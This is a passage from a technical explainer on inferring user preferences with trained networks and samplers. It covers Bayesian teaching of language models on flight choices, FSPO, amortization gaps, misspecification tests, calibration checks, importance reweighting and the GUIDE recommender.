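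They did rule out two simpler explanations. Random mistakes do not help, since Gemma reached only 45% after five rounds when they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones. The benefit also does not depend on giving the reference the right prior. The trained model reached 71% with a prior taken from Gemma's stated expectations about travelers, and 66% with the opposite prior.

A program should not use an imitating model's probabilities to judge how certain it can be about the user, because they describe what the reference would recommend. If 77.9% of users with a certain history prefer flight A, the reference recommends A to all of them. A model that imitates it perfectly therefore gives A a probability of 1, whereas one trained on correct answers would learn to give it 0.779. The ratings from 1 to 5 may be a better source. Flight recommendations calculated from the trained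 Gemma's ratings were right 72% of the time, but Qwen's ratings hardly improved with training, and recommendations based on them stayed at 36%, close to chance.

Training included conversations with all 624 simulated users, though not with the same flights. The flight test therefore does not show how the trained models would handle a θ that was missing from training. The experiments on task diversity address that question.

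### From flights to hotels and shopping

New tasks are a better test of whether the models learned to infer preferences in general. Qiu and colleagues first varied the number of flight features from two to eight, adding some that were absent from training, such as the number of bags. The trained models kept most of their advantage. The researchers then tested the models, without further training, on hotels and on a simulated web shop.

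The hotels differ in price, distance from the center, rating and amenities. The users' weights come from the same grid as before, so a model can reuse much of what it learned about flights. In the web shop, each user has a few goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL, and chooses among real products with long descriptions. Nobody has a formula for the exact posterior in this task, so Qiu and colleagues compared the results with those of models trained on the shopping task itself. All figures are for the fifth round.

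| Task and model | Before training | Correct answers | Imitation | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% (exact) |
| Hotels, Llama | 41% | 56% | 65% | 81% (exact) |
| Hotels, Qwen | 36% | 48% | 59% | 81% (exact) |
| Shopping, Gemma | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% (trained on shopping) |
| Shopping, Llama | 59% | 63% | 70% | 82% (trained on shopping) |
| Shopping, Qwen | 43% | 66% | 69% | 81% (trained on shopping) |

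Training on flight data from 624 artificial travelers thus also improved recommendations for other products. A network that takes four numbers per option could not do this, because its input cannot represent a product such as a shirt. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the conversation format, in which a user corrects a recommendation and asks for another, rather than from better inference. Both kinds of training provide this practice, so it does not explain the additional gain from imitation as easily. For Qwen in the web shop, however, that additional gain was not statistically significant.

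### Real people choosing flights

Simulated travelers never contradict themselves, and every combination of weights is equally common among them. To test whether the results held for people, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 participants, who rated how much they cared about each feature and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The models were given a person's earlier choices and predicted the next one.

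All the assistants did worse with people than the trained models and the reference had done with simulated users. The models trained by imitation improved as choices accumulated and consistently beat those trained on correct answers. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve. Most people want cheap flights, so guessing what a typical traveler wants works well. When Qiu and colleagues gave their simulated users the preferences that the participants had stated, the untrained Gemma scored around 60%, compared with 37% for the original mix of preferences. Its accuracy was lower the more a user's preferences differed from the ones it assumed by default, which is a problem for the minority who would pay more for a later departure. After Bayesian teaching, accuracy no longer fell as this difference grew.

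The models trained by imitation also predicted people's choices better than the exact reference they imitated, because the reference's choice model doesn't allow for mistakes. It gives a choice a probability of 1 if θ makes that flight the best and 0 otherwise, so a single inconsistent choice permanently rules out a person's true θ. The participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. If such lapses were independent, a person's stated θ would still be possible after four choices in only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of cases. When no θ fits all the choices, the sum Z is 0 and Bayes' rule gives no posterior.

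In the three-type example, the forecast depends heavily on whether spice-lovers ever choose B. Suppose a user chooses A nine times and B once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the posterior probability that the user is a spice-lover is 0.975, and the probability that they choose A next is 0.871. If spice-lovers never choose B, the single B rules them out. Only the indifferent type can produce both answers, so the probability of A is 0.5.

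A trained network only approximates the reference, so one contradictory choice need not change its output as drastically. Its training included no such histories, so it tolerates them only because it happens to extrapolate well. In a separate simulation, Qiu and colleagues made users sometimes pick a flight other than their favorite. The trained Gemma was more accurate than the reference when users did this between 10% and 60% of the time. All preferences were equally common in that simulation, so knowing what most travelers want cannot explain Gemma's advantage there. Such knowledge may have contributed to the result with real people, whose preferences don't match the reference's uniform prior.

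Qiu and colleagues present this as evidence that language models are more robust to noise than symbolic models. The comparison supports a narrower claim, because the reference was exact only for a choice model that does not fit people. Replacing its choice probabilities of zero and one with multinomial logit probabilities would let the reference tolerate mistakes, and the posterior over 624 users would still be easy to calculate. A fair test would include this version, with a prior based on other participants' preferences.

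### A million invented preferences

Booking a flight involves a choice among options that somebody else supplies. A chatbot also has to write the answer that its user will like. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, train a language model to do this from a few of the user's earlier comparisons. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization. Each training step has four parts:

1. Pick a simulated user.
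2. Put a few of the user's comparisons into the prompt, each with a question, two answers and the user's choice.
3. Take another question and pair of answers that the same user has judged.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the other.

The procedure resembles the training of Kobalczyk and colleagues' neural process, but here one network both infers the preference and writes the response. For the last step, Singh and colleagues use a loss called IPO:

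loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

h = log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the model from which training started. The number h therefore measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer, and the constant β sets the target for this shift. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

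The loss also handles uncertainty about the user. Suppose 77.9% of users with the same history prefer answer 1 to answer 2. If h now stands for the shift toward answer 1, and c for the target 1/(2β), the average loss is

0.779 × (h − c)² + 0.221 × (h + c)²

This is lowest at h = 0.558c. It would be lowest at h = c if everyone preferred answer 1, and at h = 0 if opinions were evenly split. So the model shifts less when a user's history leaves more doubt, and in principle one could recover the posterior predictive probability from the size of the shift.

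N binary comparisons have 2ᴺ possible outcomes, so eight can distinguish at most 256 kinds of user. To make better use of limited comparisons, Singh and colleagues have the model first write a description of the user, such as "family-oriented", and then use it to answer the question. They train this step on pairs of descriptions, rewarding the one closer to the simulated user's true description. The description plays the role of θ in neural posterior estimation, but the model writes only one description instead of a distribution over descriptions, so the text alone does not show how uncertain the inference is.

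Large collections of comparisons by identifiable people are hard to obtain, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. They found that diverse data and consistent structure in each user's preferences were crucial for transfer to real users. To increase diversity, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question and write answers from each of them, which produced more varied answers than making the sampling more random. To make each user's preferences consistent, they had a model add detail to vague user descriptions until they determined which answer the user would prefer.

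These requirements partly conflict with realism. Real people often have no clear preference between two answers, and people in the flight study could be inconsistent even when asked to stick to their stated tastes. Refining every description until it gives a clear preference removes such cases from the training population. This makes each comparison more informative but gives the model less practice with ambiguous evidence.

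Singh and colleagues tested the model on up to 1,500 synthetic users in three areas: reviews of films and books, explanations for different levels of education, and open-ended questions. In an automatic evaluation, its answers beat those of a model without personalization 87% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. In a study with real people, who asked open-ended questions, its answers won 70% of the time.

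The 70% win rate with real participants is encouraging, because the preferences used in training were all synthetic. The 87% figure averages three areas while the 70% figure covers only one, and the judges differed too, so the drop does not measure the loss from simulation to reality. A win over an unpersonalized model also does not show that the comparisons identified each person's taste, since training on a million preferences may have taught the model to write answers that most people like better. An experiment could separate these effects by giving the model one participant's comparisons while it answered another's questions. If the win rate stayed near 70%, the improvement would have little to do with the individual user.

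## How a trained network's errors differ from a sampler's

A sampler and a well-trained network both approximate the posterior implied by the prior and choice model, so they share any errors that come from a wrong prior or choice model. Each method also makes its own errors in approximating that posterior.

### What goes wrong in each method

A sampler's basic error is random. If a user chose A twice, the exact probability that they are a spice-lover is 0.746. An estimate from 100 independent draws is typically off by about 0.044, and one from 10,000 draws by about 0.004. Markov chain Monte Carlo needs more draws for the same accuracy because neighboring steps are similar.

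A sampler can also fail to move between peaks. Suppose again that a posterior has two equal peaks at −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at the peaks, so a chain that takes small steps may stay near one peak for its whole run. Its draws then look as steady as those of a chain that has converged. Researchers therefore start several chains in different places and compare them. If each of four chains starts near a randomly chosen peak, all four start near the same one in one case out of eight, and their draws then match but miss half the posterior. If some chains are stuck at each peak, researchers can see that there are two, but the share of draws at each depends on where the chains started.

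A network's errors are mostly systematic. Its output family may be too simple, as when a diagonal Gaussian has to represent a ridge. The shared function may also give a poor output for a particular person because the network is too small, its training was too short, or the person's choices require extrapolation. Drawing more values of θ from the network's distribution, q, gives a more precise estimate of q but does not bring q closer to the exact posterior.

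| Source of error | Network | Sampler | What extra computation for one person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior or choice model | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Too few draws | Slight, since draws are cheap | Yes | Take more draws |
| Chain stuck at one peak | No | Yes | Run longer or from new starting points |
| Output family too simple | Yes | No | Reweight the draws or run a sampler |
| Output set badly for this person | Yes | No | Optimize the output, reweight the draws or run a sampler |

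The remedies in the last two rows need a formula for the prior and the choice model, or a good approximation to one.

### The amortization gap

The last two rows of the table correspond to two parts of the KL divergence. Let p be one person's exact posterior, q the network's output, and q* the best distribution for that person in the same output family. Then

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q* ‖ p) + [ KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p) ]

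*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) calls the first term the approximation gap and the term in brackets the amortization gap. In the two-peak example, the best single bell curve covers one peak and has a divergence of 0.693. If a network outputs a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the divergence is 0.806. Optimizing the curve for this person would remove the amortization gap of 0.113, but only a more flexible output, such as a normalizing flow, could remove the remaining 0.693.

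The tutorial reports that both gaps contribute significantly to the total error, while *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) attributes most of the error to amortization. A larger network can reduce the amortization gap on the training data, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* warns that an overly flexible network can overfit, and recommends limiting its capacity.

Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, asked when a single shared function can match a separate optimization for each person. It can in what they call a simple hierarchical model, such as Braun and McAuliffe's, where each shopper's purchases depend only on that shopper's θ, which is drawn from a shared population distribution. Other shoppers' purchases affect everyone's posterior in the same way, through the population distribution, so two shoppers with identical purchases have identical best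 approximations. A function from purchases to approximations therefore exists, and a flexible enough network can represent it.

One of their examples has an exact formula. Suppose each person gives a single rating xₙ, which is the sum of an unknown population average, a personal deviation zₙ multiplied by τ, and noise with variance σ². The prior on each zₙ is a standard normal distribution. The best approximation for zₙ has the mean

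τ / (σ² + τ²) × (xₙ − x̄)

where x̄ is the average rating, and its variance is the same for everybody. A straight line and one variance, three numbers in all, therefore replace a separate fit for each person, however many people there are. With 10,000 simulated ratings, this shared function reached the same result as the separate fits about ten times faster. In a nonlinear version, a network with two layers of four units was enough to close the gap. However, some training runs failed to converge, depending on the random starting weights, and the separate fits were more robust.

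No such function exists when identical observations have different posteriors. Suppose a diner's taste drifts from day to day, and the goal is to infer each day's taste from the orders. Two days with the same order can have different posteriors because the orders on the surrounding days differ. This is a hidden Markov model, and Margossian and Blei prove that for some of these models the gap remains however flexible the network is, unless its input includes the whole sequence of observations. If today's taste instead depends only on yesterday's order, adding that order to the input is enough.

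Margossian and Blei compare the network with separately optimized distributions that leave out correlations, so closing the amortization gap still leaves an approximation gap, and the posterior remains inexact. Their theorem covers only the people whose data went into the fit. They leave open how accurate the network is on new data, although inference networks are usually built for that purpose. As an informal check, they suggest starting from the network's output and optimizing the separate approximations for a few steps. If the result improves, the network may be too simple. A lack of improvement is weaker evidence that the network is adequate, because a difficult optimization can take many steps to make progress.

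### The same mistake for every similar person

Suppose 10,000 users each choose A twice. A sampler run separately for each user, with 100 independent draws per run, typically misses the exact value of 0.746 by about 0.044, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Averaged over all users, these errors nearly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.0004. A network that outputs 0.70 has a similar error for any one user, but it is 0.046 too low for all of them, so averaging does not reduce the error.

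The errors a trained network repeats across similar users matter for a company estimating how many of its customers like spice, and for empirical Bayes methods that average many people's posteriors to learn the prior. These errors also matter for people with an unusual history in common, who may all get the same bad recommendations. But a developer who finds such an error for one user can fix it for all similar users by retraining the network.

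Sampler errors cancel only if the runs don't share a fault. If a program starts every chain near the same peak or discards too few early steps, all its users' estimates will be off in the same direction.

### When the choice model is wrong

If people do not choose as the model assumes, a converged sampler still returns the assumed model's posterior. Kühmichel and colleagues point out that a network's output can deviate from this posterior and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update.

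Repeated choices between A and B provide a simple test. Under the Bradley-Terry model with any prior, another choice of A either raises the forecast probability that the user will choose A next or leaves it unchanged. A converged sampler's forecasts follow this rule even when the model describes the user badly, but a network's may not. If a user chose A more times in a row than anyone did in training, one more A might lower the network's forecast from 0.88 to 0.80.

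*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) compared a network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a drift-diffusion model. Both methods inferred five parameters from simulated reaction times in two experimental conditions: a drift and a barrier for each condition, and the time spent on everything other than deciding. When the data came from the assumed model, the two posteriors were very similar. In one test, Schmitt and colleagues replaced 10% of the observations with very slow responses, as if the participant's mind had wandered, and the posteriors differed considerably.

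Both methods used the same model and data, so at least one of them had missed the exact posterior. It was probably the network, since Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does not depend on training data and the two methods had agreed on clean data. The sampler's answer was not necessarily closer to the participant's true parameters, because the slow responses distort the exact posterior as well. Departing from exact inference can even help, as it did when tuned language models predicted real travelers' choices better than the exact reference. But nothing in the training ensures that the departure will help.

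### Recognizing unfamiliar choices

Users can at least detect when a person's data look unlike the network's training data. Many inference networks first compress the data into a short list of numbers, the learned summary. Schmitt and colleagues add a penalty during training that makes the summaries of simulated data follow a standard normal distribution. Real data that the simulator could not have produced should then have summaries that are unlikely under that distribution.

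They measure this with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of summaries:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

With a suitable measure of similarity, the discrepancy between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. To decide whether a discrepancy is suspiciously large, the test compares it with those computed for many simulated sets of the same size. The test has little power when there are very few real data sets, although five were enough in a model of COVID-19 outbreaks. If each person counts as one data set, a service could therefore detect an unusual group of users more easily than an unusual individual.

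The number of summaries affects what the test can detect. Schmitt and colleagues trained networks to estimate the two means of a Gaussian distribution from 100 observations, using either two or four summaries. Two are enough for the exact posterior, which depends only on the averages of the observations. With two summaries, the test detected a wrong prior but not a wrong noise level. With four, it detected both, but the network's posterior was also further off when the noise level was wrong.

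The same trade-off applies to choices. In the three-type example, the numbers of As and Bs are enough to calculate the posterior. Someone who chooses A ten times and then B ten times has probably changed their mind, but a network that keeps only the counts cannot distinguish this person from one who alternated. Its output will still match the exact posterior of the assumed model. A network that also keeps information about order could detect the change, but the unusual order could distort its posterior.

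Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, use a test for single data sets. With s for the summary of one person's choices, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the summaries in training, they compute the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

The test flags a person whose distance is greater than 95% of the distances in the training data, so it also flags about one in 20 people who do fit the model. A small distance does not guarantee an accurate posterior.

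A small distance does not guarantee that the choice model fits, either. Suppose each user makes 20 choices and the summary is the number of As. With equal shares of the three types, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 6.5. A spice-lover who follows the model chooses A 17.6 times on average, a distance of 1.2. One who answers half the questions at random chooses A about 13.8 times, a distance of 0.6. The second user therefore appears more typical under this test, although only the first chooses as the model assumes.

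### Checking calibration on simulated people

Simulation-based calibration tests whether a network's posteriors have the right width and position on average. For a single weight in θ, it works as follows:

1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a person's choices.
2. Run the network on these choices and draw 99 values of θ from its output.
3. Count how many of the 99 values are lower than the true one.
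4. Repeat for many simulated people, and check whether all counts from 0 to 99 are about equally common.

Given the choices, the true θ is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the network outputs that posterior, the true value is one of 100 draws from the same distribution, so it is equally likely to have any rank among them. If the output is too narrow, the true value is often lower or higher than nearly all the draws. The check usually requires hundreds of simulated data sets. Kühmichel and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which needs a new run for each data set, but very little with a trained network.

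An accurate network must pass the check, but passing doesn't show that a network is accurate. A network that ignores the choices and always returns the prior passes perfectly, because the true θ and the 99 draws all come from the prior. In the three-type example, such a network would give every user a one-third probability of being a spice-lover, which matches the actual share of spice-lovers. The DeepSets network that Mittal and colleagues tested on linear classification had apparently learned to return the prior, so it might well have passed.

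Li and colleagues therefore also plot the network's estimates against the true values. A network that returns the prior is easy to spot in this plot because it gives everyone the same estimate. Another remedy is to rank the probability of the observed choices under each θ instead of θ itself. For users in the three-type example who have made two choices, 51% of the time the true type makes those choices more probable than a type drawn from the prior does, and 11% of the time it makes them less probable. The two percentages would be equal if the types were drawn from the exact posterior.

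Even with these additions, the check averages over the training population. If one user in 1,000 gets a badly wrong posterior, the pattern of ranks hardly changes. The check also uses simulated choices, so it cannot show how the network handles real people whose choices differ from the simulated ones. Li and colleagues mention two tests for a single data set. Posterior simulation-based calibration needs new simulations for every data set, and the local classifier two-sample test depends heavily on how well its classifier is designed and trained.

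### Reweighting the network's draws

When the prior and the choice model have formulas, importance sampling can correct the network's output for one person. Each value of θ drawn from q gets the weight

w = p(θ) × p(choices | θ) / q(θ | choices)

Weighted averages of the draws then approach the exact posterior averages as the number of draws grows, as long as q gives some probability to every plausible θ. The normalizing sum Z cancels when the program divides by the total weight.

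Suppose the network outputs q = (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) for a user who chose A twice, when the exact posterior is (0.014, 0.240, 0.746). It would then predict A as the next choice with probability 0.614 instead of 0.779. The table shows how reweighting corrects this when 100 draws contain the three types in exact proportion to q. The weights are divided by Z to make them easier to read.

| θ | Draws | Weight per draw | Total weight |
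|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 0.137 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.481 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.865 | 74.6 |

The total weights have the same proportions as the exact posterior. In practice the number of draws of each type varies, and unequal weights make the result noisier. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is about 66, so the 100 weighted draws are about as informative as 66 draws from the exact posterior.

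The method can fail without warning if q almost rules out a plausible type. With q = (0.10, 0.899, 0.001), 100 draws are worth only about 0.2 exact draws. But nine times in ten, the sample contains no spice-lover, so the weights are fairly even and the effective sample size calculated from the draws is about 98. The reweighted forecast is then 0.480, the same as if the prior had no spice-lovers. If one spice-lover does appear, it receives about 97% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 1.

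Li and colleagues use a refined version, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling, which fits a curve to the largest weights and replaces them with smoothed values. The curve's shape parameter, k̂, indicates how much the result depends on a few extreme weights. With more than 2,000 draws, Li and colleagues accept results with k̂ up to 0.7. But k̂ also depends on which draws the network produced. If the network gives spice-lovers a probability of 0.001, a set of 2,000 draws will contain none about one time in seven.

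The training objective affects how often this happens. If θ has few dimensions, reweighting can usually correct the overly wide distributions that forward KL tends to produce, but it cannot restore the peaks that reverse KL tends to miss, because no draws fall there. Reweighting also cannot work with a network that outputs only the probability of the next choice, because such a network provides no q(θ | choices).

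### A network first, a sampler when needed

Li and colleagues combine these checks into a procedure for large collections of data sets. If each data set holds one person's choices, it has three steps:

1. Run the network for everyone, and accept its output for people whose Mahalanobis distance is below the threshold.
2. For the others, reweight the network's draws and accept the result if k̂ is at most 0.7.
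3. For those who still remain, run a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with many parallel chains, starting from the network's draws.

Most people then get an answer almost immediately, and the sampler runs only for difficult cases. Li and colleagues report that this was more efficient on tens of thousands of data sets and that the posteriors remained high quality.

The first step is the weakest because it accepts an output without comparing it with the exact posterior. Li and colleagues note that going straight to reweighting is often worthwhile when the likelihood is quick to compute. The Bradley-Terry and multinomial logit likelihoods are, so a preference service that uses these models could reweight everyone's draws. Starting the chains from the network's draws saves time, but if the network has missed a peak of the posterior, all the chains may start far from that peak and miss it too.

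The procedure also does not correct misspecification. If the test flags someone because they do not choose the way the model assumes, the second and third steps produce an accurate posterior for the wrong model. The service should therefore keep the warning even after the sampler has converged.

Straub and colleagues combine the two methods differently, using a network that predicts a person's best action inside a sampler that infers θ. Running the sampler for longer reduces random error but not the network's error, because the chain converges to the posterior implied by the network's predictions. If those predictions are biased for some values of θ, the bias affects the estimates for everyone with similar behavior.

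### Giving the choices less weight

Statisticians sometimes respond to a doubtful choice model by weakening its influence. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β:

p_β(θ | choices) ∝ p(θ) × p(choices | θ)^β

With β = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with β = 0 it is the prior. With β = 0.5, two choices of A count as one, so the predicted probability that the next choice is A is 0.693 instead of 0.779.

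Tempering reduces confidence but does not correct the choice model. The spice-lover who answers half the questions at random might choose A 69 times out of 100. With equal shares of the three types, the ordinary posterior then gives a probability of 0.995 that this person is indifferent. Tempering with β = 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.936, but it still approaches 1 with more choices.

A sampler needs a new run for every value of β. In *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) train one network that takes the data and β as input, so a researcher can vary β and see at once how much the conclusions depend on it. In one version, they simulate ordinary pairs of θ and data and weight each pair by p(data | θ)^(β−1), using a second network to estimate the likelihood when it has no formula. In another, they generate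 pairs from the tempered distribution with Langevin dynamics, a sampler that follows the slope of the log probability and adds random noise.

On four standard test problems, none of which involves preferences, the results were broadly comparable to those of samplers run separately for each β. The weighted version worked best when β was close to 1. Further away, a few pairs received most of the weight, and the effective sample size fell. Weighting also cannot add data that the simulator never produces. Unexpected choices are a main reason for tempering, but they may be missing from the training data, so the weighted version offers only limited protection against a badly wrong choice model.

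### GUIDE: an explicit posterior with a language model as interpreter

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to interpret and write text in *GUIDE*, a system released in September 2026 that asks people about their preferences and recommends an option. An explicit posterior represents what the system has inferred. It consists of 200 particles, each of which is a possible θ with a weight that represents its probability. After each answer, the program updates every particle:

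log weight ← log weight + log p(answer | θ)

With three particles at −2, 0 and 2, this is the same calculation as in the three-type table. For choices between two options, GUIDE uses the Bradley-Terry model. It can also ask which of two features matters more, or whether the user has a firm rule, such as a maximum level of risk. The program estimates how much each question would reduce its uncertainty about the ranking of the options. It then adjusts these estimates for factors such as how well each type of question has worked recently, and asks the question with the highest score.

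Free text also changes the weights. A language model reads a statement such as "I love volatility" and gives each feature a positive or negative score. The program turns these scores into a limited change in each particle's log weight. Tiwari and colleagues call this a quasi-likelihood because it does not come from a model of how often people with a given θ would make the statement.

The size of this change is therefore a design decision. Suppose a user in the spice example writes "I love spicy food", and the program adds −1, 0 and 1 to the three log weights. The probability of a spice-lover rises from 0.333 to 0.665, which is between the effects of one and two choices of A. If the program adds −2, 0 and 2 instead, it rises to 0.867, more than after three choices of A. Data on what people write and then choose could show which scale is right. Reading the text is also an amortized step, so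 if the language model misinterprets a common phrase, it will make similar errors for everyone who uses that phrase.

GUIDE's particles have a sampler's weaknesses. If none of the 200 particles is close to a user's θ, reweighting them cannot represent that user well, so GUIDE replaces particles from time to time and applies all earlier answers to the new ones. Its prior comes from rules about how preferences differ between groups, which a program extracts from a survey of investors. A developer can inspect and edit each rule before it affects a user, which is not possible with a prior stored in a network's weights.

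Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five investors simulated by a language model, with 50 runs each. Each system recommended one of 75 portfolios after every question. GUIDE's average regret, the utility lost by not recommending the best portfolio, was 0.278 after the first question, compared with 0.678 and 0.651 for two earlier systems, OPEN and PEBOL. After five questions it was 0.038, more than 90% below both. However, GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the earlier systems used the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

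A version of GUIDE that asked only for choices between two options started with almost the same regret, 0.279. Versions without the survey-based prior, the search for relevant features, or both started above 0.44. The early advantage therefore came mainly from the prior and the choice of features, not from the variety of questions.

For two of the investors, the full system's regret quickly reached a minimum and then fluctuated, while the version limited to pairwise choices improved more steadily and ended with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type disturbed a posterior that was already accurate. Quasi-likelihoods that give some answers too much weight could have the same effect. The simulated investors had linear utility functions, as GUIDE assumes, so the tests do not show how its posterior behaves when the choice model is wrong.
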